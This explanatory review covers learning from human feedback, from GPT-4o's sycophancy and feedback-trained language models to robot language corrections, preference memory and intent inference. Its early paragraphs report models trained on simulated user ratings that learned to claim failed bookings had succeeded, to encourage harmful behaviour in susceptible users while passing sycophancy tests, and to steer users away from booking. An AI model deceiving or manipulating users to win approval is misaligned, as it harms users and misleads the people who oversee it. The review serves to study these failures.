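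Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users who tried it seemed to like it. Its user trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so part of the check relied on the same signal used in training. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may be a better target, but a model could still learn to raise it without helping the user.

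Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users gave worse ratings when told about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. A thumbs-up from a user who can't see the failure is weak evidence that they got a ticket, but it still counts in full as a reward.

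In a simulated therapy task, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward it for doing so, even when they made up only 2% of users. It behaved well with the others, and its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed. Adding safety data to the training helped little. Filtering out harmful conversations stopped the model's false claims about bookings, but it began steering users away from booking instead. Because the users were simulated, the experiments show that training can produce this behaviour but not how often it would in practice.

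Evidence from real users suggests that the incentive exists. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with the potential to disempower users received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Sycophancy has also persisted since the GPT-4o episode. All the models tested in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gave more arguments for a user's position than against it, with no significant trend since 2024.

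### Learning from what users write back

Users can explain in a written reply what was wrong with an answer, which they can't do with a thumbs-down. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such feedback in two large collections of chatbot conversations. Praise was rare and sometimes misleading, because some users praised the model for complying with harmful requests, so the researchers concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers, either with the complaint or from the original request alone, and trained smaller models on the results.

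For one small model, using the complaints raised the score on a set of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86. On longer, more complex requests, it lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4, below the untrained model's 26.0. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning from complaints may teach a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which makes its answers worse when the request is already clear.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They had models revise faulty answers with and without seeing users' complaints. On real conversations, seeing the complaints raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. But when only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, a language-model judge preferred it in just 34% of cases for the large model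 and 54% for the small one.

Human checks agreed only weakly with the automatic test of whether a real problem had been fixed, so those figures are uncertain. Agreement was much better for errors that the researchers had inserted, and the judge still missed the large model's correction of those errors 45% of the time. This is good evidence that automatic judges undervalue complaints. It doesn't fully answer Liu and colleagues, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared revised answers and did not train models on them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that only about half of the complaints should apply to everyone. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has revealed a personal preference, not a general fault in the answer.

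Other training experiments have had better results. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) also rewrote answers in response to users' complaints, and took account of each user's past conversations. Ten human judges preferred the trained model to the original in 72.6% of comparisons. The complaints were useful largely because a reward model, which is itself a model of human preferences, filtered out poor examples. In an automated evaluation, the gain was 23.4 points with this filtering and only 2.5 without it.

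Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, let the language model interpret the reply itself. For each word or word fragment in its original answer, the model calculates a probability twice, once as usual and once with the user's reply added to the prompt. Training then uses the difference:

signal = log P(word | conversation, reply) − log P(word | conversation)

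Suppose a user asks for only a yes or no and the model adds an explanation. If the user complains, the probability of the first extra word might fall from 0.6 to 0.2. The signal is −1.1, and training makes the word less likely. An unrelated reply, such as a new arithmetic question, barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it. EMPATHIC's network could not have filtered out the Space Invaders player's expression in this way, because the network has no access to the context.

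An eight-billion-parameter model improved on all five benchmarks after training on 14,000 conversations selected for containing feedback. Its win rate on one benchmark rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on randomly chosen conversations produced smaller gains and slightly reduced performance on difficult prompts. The method still depends on the user's intentions, even though it does not reward the model for getting a pleasant reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

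## What do spoken corrections show about intent?

Someone watching a robot can often see a mistake coming and say something in time to prevent it, whereas a chatbot user can only complain after the answer appears. Cui has studied these language corrections, such as "to the right" or "tilt down a little bit", with people who steer a robot arm by joystick. The arm can move in six ways (three directions and three rotations), but the joystick has only two axes. With a simple controller, the person has to switch between modes that each cover two of the six movements, which is slow and tiring.

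### How a correction changes the controls

Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, built LILAC, a form of shared autonomy, which means that a person and a learned model divide control of the robot. The person names the task, for instance "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", then steers. The model sets what each joystick direction does:

action = B(state, language) × joystick input

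The joystick input is two numbers and the action is six, so B is a table with six rows and two columns. A small neural network recomputes B as the arm moves. To simplify, suppose the arm can only move forward, move up and tilt. While the person carries the book to the shelf, pushing the joystick left might produce the movement (0.8, 0.6, 0), which is forward and up. If the book arrives at the wrong angle, the person says "tilt down a little bit", and the same push now produces (0, 0, 1), which is only a tilt.

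The training data contain robot movements but no joystick positions, so a second network compresses each movement to two numbers, and B has to reconstruct the movement from them. This pushes B towards the two directions that matter most in that situation. After training, the researchers discard the second network, and the joystick supplies the two numbers.

Corrections go on a stack. The newest one determines the controls until the person presses a button to remove it, which brings back the previous correction or the original instruction. A language model, GPT-3, also labels each utterance by whether its meaning depends on the objects present. "Towards the blue marker" does, so the network receives the positions of the arm and the objects. For utterances that don't, such as "tilt down", the network receives a fixed input, so the correction works the same way everywhere. One demonstration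 of "to the left" can therefore be enough, whereas the researchers would otherwise have had to demonstrate it in many different positions.

LILAC learns a control mapping but no reward function, so it has nothing that scores a book on the shelf above a book on the floor. If the person lets go of the joystick, the input and the action are both zero, whatever the person has said. The person supplies the intent throughout, and the model only makes it easier to carry out.

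LILAC can work with so little information about the goal because the person is still steering. Someone may say "to the right" because the gripper is about to miss a drawer knob, or because it is about to hit a glass bowl. LILAC doesn't need the reason, but a robot acting alone would, since the two reasons call for different behaviour later.

### What LILAC's users could and couldn't say

Twelve university students, four of whom had operated a robot remotely before, tested LILAC. Each did three of five tasks: throwing away crumpled paper, moving a marker to a holder, opening a drawer, shelving a book with a few millimetres to spare, and watering a plant (with marbles in place of water). The researchers had recorded 50 demonstrations of the full tasks and spent under two hours demonstrating corrections.

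They compared LILAC with a robot that carried out the spoken instruction autonomously and with LILA, an earlier joystick system that takes one instruction for the whole task. All three used the same training data. LILAC did significantly better than both at grasping the object, transferring it and completing the task, and users preferred it on six of seven survey measures. In one trial of the plant task, the autonomous robot knocked over the cup. A LILA user reached the cup but couldn't control the robot precisely enough to grasp it, while a LILAC user managed with two corrections in quick succession. LILA also lacked the gate, so the study doesn't separate the gate's effect from that of the corrections.

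Corrections such as "rotate" and "tilt" were ambiguous because some people meant them from their own point of view and others from the robot's. LILAC processes each utterance on its own, so it can't handle "no, the other way" or "undo that". It also replaces each utterance with the most similar one in its training data. This makes it robust to small changes in wording, but a request unlike anything in the data still gets the nearest match.

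Some participants soon abandoned the controls that came with the original instruction and did most of the task through corrections, moving the robot one axis at a time. Cui and colleagues describe this as turning LILAC into "a glorified end-effector control". These users may have completed the task, but their corrections provide little evidence of what was wrong with the robot's behaviour, and a learner that counted each one as a complaint would badly misinterpret them.

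### Learning a reward from what people say

A remark can also be evidence about a lasting preference. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, a study that did not involve Cui, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) learned reward functions from comments such as "move farther from the stove". They point out that a choice between two trajectories carries at most one bit of information. A comment can carry more, for example up to three bits if the person was equally likely to make any of eight comments.

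Their method represents a trajectory as a list of numbers, φ, and a comment as a change to that list, ψ. The trajectory the person would have liked better is then φ + ψ, and the reward model learns from two kinds of comparison, using the same formula as RLHF:

- φ + ψ is better than φ, because the person asked for the change.
- φ + ψ is better than φ + ψ′, where ψ′ is any other comment, because the person could have asked for that instead.

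Most of the extra information comes from the second comparison. Someone who mentions the stove also indicates that, at that moment, they care more about distance from it than about speed. In simulation, using both comparisons worked better than using either alone. But the second comparison assumes that people mention the most valuable improvement, when they may just mention the one that is most noticeable or easiest to put into words.

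Ten people then taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon near a pan, giving 20 comments in one condition and 20 pairwise choices in the other. They rated the comment-based method 23.9% higher on average in a survey, and the trajectories it learned also got better ratings. Each comment took 11.3% less time than a choice, even though participants had to type, because they watched one trajectory instead of two. Still, only six of the ten found comments convenient, compared with eight for choices.

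So a comment can be more useful than a choice, even accounting for the time it takes, at least when the system understands it. Here the system had learned in advance from several hundred trajectories involving the same objects, and each comment concerned a single feature, such as speed. Hirota and colleagues give "Be careful around that stove" as an example of a comment the system can't yet handle.

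### Remembering a correction

LILAC forgets every correction when the task ends, so the person has to repeat it next time. Zha, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections*, built a system called DROC that keeps them. It uses GPT-4 to break an instruction into steps and write code for each one. When a person interrupts, DROC handles the correction as follows:

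1. GPT-4 judges whether the correction concerns the plan ("you should open the drawer first") or the current movement ("move a little bit to the right").
2. For a movement, it also judges what the words depend on. "Keep going" depends on the last correction, while "move right a little bit" depends on nothing earlier.
3. It rewrites the plan or the code, and the robot continues.
4. When the step or plan is finished, GPT-4 extracts whatever might be useful again, such as a grip position, a limit of the robot or a preference of the user, and saves it.
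5. For a new task, DROC retrieves knowledge from similar past tasks. It also compares images of the objects, because a grip that suits a horizontal handle won't suit a knob.

The second step deals with some of the phrases that LILAC failed on. DROC also has to determine what "forward" is relative to. The researchers noticed that people usually speak relative to the object, so "forward" while opening a drawer means towards the drawer.

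The researchers compared DROC with Code as Policies, an earlier system that treats each correction as a new instruction and stores nothing. In the first round of movement tasks, DROC needed less than half as many corrections, and after two rounds it needed few or none. Three of the researchers gave these corrections, and they knew better than most users which phrasings the system could process.

The tests on plans compared DROC with a version that retrieved old plans without extracting knowledge from them. On new tasks, DROC needed an average of 0.5 corrections instead of 1 when the knowledge was a user preference, 0.67 instead of 1.33 when it concerned feasibility, and none instead of 1.5 when it was common sense. Each scenario had only three trials.

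DROC learned that "White shelf is full" while shelving a book and used that fact when shelving a DVD. It also stored the fact that the user doesn't drink black coffee. The coffee preference may hold for years, but the shelf stops being full once someone removes a book. DROC updates its record of objects after its own actions and after corrections, but it has no way to know when a person has cleared the shelf. Preferences can be temporary too. A user who says "Put the scissors in the white drawer" could mean always, or could mean only today because the other drawer is stuck, and the wording is the same either way. All the planning tests used tasks where the stored knowledge applied, so they could not show whether DROC would set it aside when it didn't.

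### Corrections in language-model assistants

The same problem now arises in language-model assistants, which have far more users. According to *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for harmful effects of memory, ChatGPT may extract memories after each turn, and Claude may do so at the end of a session. Many deployed assistants then put all the memories into the prompt of every new conversation.

Storing a correction doesn't ensure that the assistant follows it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected one person's corrections to coding agents over about two months and tested six models on 19 later tasks. With no access to the corrections, the models followed 31.6% of the relevant preferences. A memory system that retrieved up to five past records raised this to 42.5%, and putting all the preferences in the prompt as written rules raised it to 55%. Agents often acknowledged a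 rule, or repeated it in their plans, and then broke it.

Zhou and colleagues got 70.1% by giving each rule explicit conditions and checking the agent's work against it. Their full system, TellOnce, is also designed to distinguish lasting corrections from passing ones. It doesn't store single-task instructions, and it doesn't activate a rule if the scope of a correction is unclear. In tests with simulated users, one model broke preferences in 34.7% of cases with TellOnce and 73.6% with the best rival system, while doing its tasks about equally well. The researchers tested changes to existing rules mostly in isolation, so there is less evidence on how the system handles users who keep changing their minds.

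Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, identify a reason retrieval fails. Memory systems usually look for text similar to the current request, but a correction such as "include the USD symbol" does not resemble a question about a particular company. Their system turns corrections into rules and inserts each one at the point in the task where it applies. Agents followed 95% of corrections this way, compared with 55% when the system retrieved pieces of old conversations. They designed both the benchmark and the system, so the 95% figure may be lower elsewhere. If two colleagues disagree, the system follows the one making the request, then the majority, and otherwise applies neither rule.

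Assistants also apply preferences when they shouldn't. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) gave eight current models a stored preference and the same request in two situations, only one of which called for the preference. The models used it in both situations in 71 to 92% of pairs, and answered both appropriately in only 3.6 to 18.3%.

In one pair of situations, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order. In the second situation, the user has only enough credit for coffee from an urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee when it could pick from four written replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later. Even among pairs where a model had picked the right reply in both situations, it overused the preference in at least 71.8% of the pairs when writing freely. The models can therefore often recognise that a preference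 doesn't apply but still apply it in their own answers.

The benchmark may overstate the problem somewhat. Someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might agree with Claude. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that offered one option for each situation, although a user might find them helpful when the assistant can't be sure. But neither point seems enough to explain rates above 70%.

Developers can reduce these errors with rules of precedence. In the system described in *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026), a current request overrides a stored preference, and a stated preference overrides an inferred one. The system adds an inferred preference only after consistent evidence from several sessions, and it can't automatically restore one that the user has rejected. These rules settle explicit conflicts, but they wouldn't help with the coffee, because the user never asked for urn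 coffee. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead has users judge replies that use their memories in different ways, then trains a reward model on whether and how a memory should affect the answer.

### Inferring intent from how people steer and look

Cui has more recently worked on inferring what people want before they say it. *Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes software for people who steer a mobile robot by hand. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, lists what the person might be trying to do, then uses the robot's recent movements to pick the most likely goal. The software runs this prediction several times in parallel and offers help only if enough of the answers agree. If the person accepts, the robot completes that step on its own and returns control.

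Thirteen people did tasks such as shelving objects and going through doors. They succeeded 88.9% of the time with Casper and 76.4% when steering without help. A Bayesian method that inferred the target from the gripper's distance to each object had a 45% success rate. In separate tests, a version of that method that also applied the noisy-choice formula from Bayesian IRL to the person's joystick movements did about as well as the simpler version, and worse than Casper.

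In one of the errors, the gripper, holding a jar of pasta, passed close to a box of sweetener, and the older methods predicted that the person wanted to pour the pasta into the box. Casper predicted the pan. In Bayesian terms, the vision-language model contributes a better prior about what people do with pasta. The same prior will make predictions worse for anyone who wants something unusual. The request for confirmation is therefore important, because repeated runs of one model can all produce the same wrong guess.

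*Intent at a Glance* (Tay, Yan and colleagues, 2026) goes further with GAMMA, a system that lets people direct a robot arm just by looking at objects through smart glasses. If someone looks at a glass of milk and then at a microwave, GAMMA infers that the milk should go in the microwave and that the robot must open the door first. The best model identified the intent in 94% of laboratory scenes and 73% of more varied ones.

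Six students compared GAMMA with a panel of on-screen buttons, operated by gaze, that moved the arm bit by bit. GAMMA took less than half as much of their time and was less frustrating. The researchers expected people to prefer it, but four of the six preferred the panel, mostly because it gave them more direct control. GAMMA often chose a poor grip, and users couldn't easily rescue a failed attempt, so some may have objected to its mistakes rather than its autonomy. Casper's users, who approved each step, were more satisfied with it than with steering unaided. Neither study included participants with disabilities, although both systems are meant partly for them.

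### When help gets in the way of learning

Even a robot that correctly infers the current task may miss something else the person wants. A learner driver wants to park the car now, and probably also wants to be able to park without help. *Proximal State Nudging* tries to serve both goals by steering people towards situations where they have most to learn. It estimates this from the difference that help makes:

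learnability of a state = expected reward with help − expected reward without help

The difference is small when a situation is easy, because the person doesn't need help, and when it is so hard that help achieves little. The planner gives equal weight to learnability and task performance. It also reduces its share of control where learnability is high. If the normal share is 80% and learnability is 0.5, the share falls to 40%. This method assumes that people learn most where help makes the most difference, which is plausible, but it doesn't measure learning directly.

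Sixty people, mostly students, took part in two simulated driving tasks. In each task, ten practised with the new method, ten with ordinary shared control and ten alone, and all then drove without help. On a racetrack, people who practised with the new method improved their lap times about five times as much as those who used ordinary shared control. Those who practised alone improved the most, but they had more than twice as many collisions during practice as those using the new method. In parallel parking, the new method clearly helped mainly when the car started at an unfamiliar angle, and ordinary shared control was the safest during practice.

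The experiments lasted about an hour, so they show that people learn less under ordinary assistance, but not that they lose existing skills. The researchers also chose the equal weighting themselves. A commuter who only wants to park might reasonably object to a lesson, and the car could not infer from their steering whether they wanted to learn or just to park.
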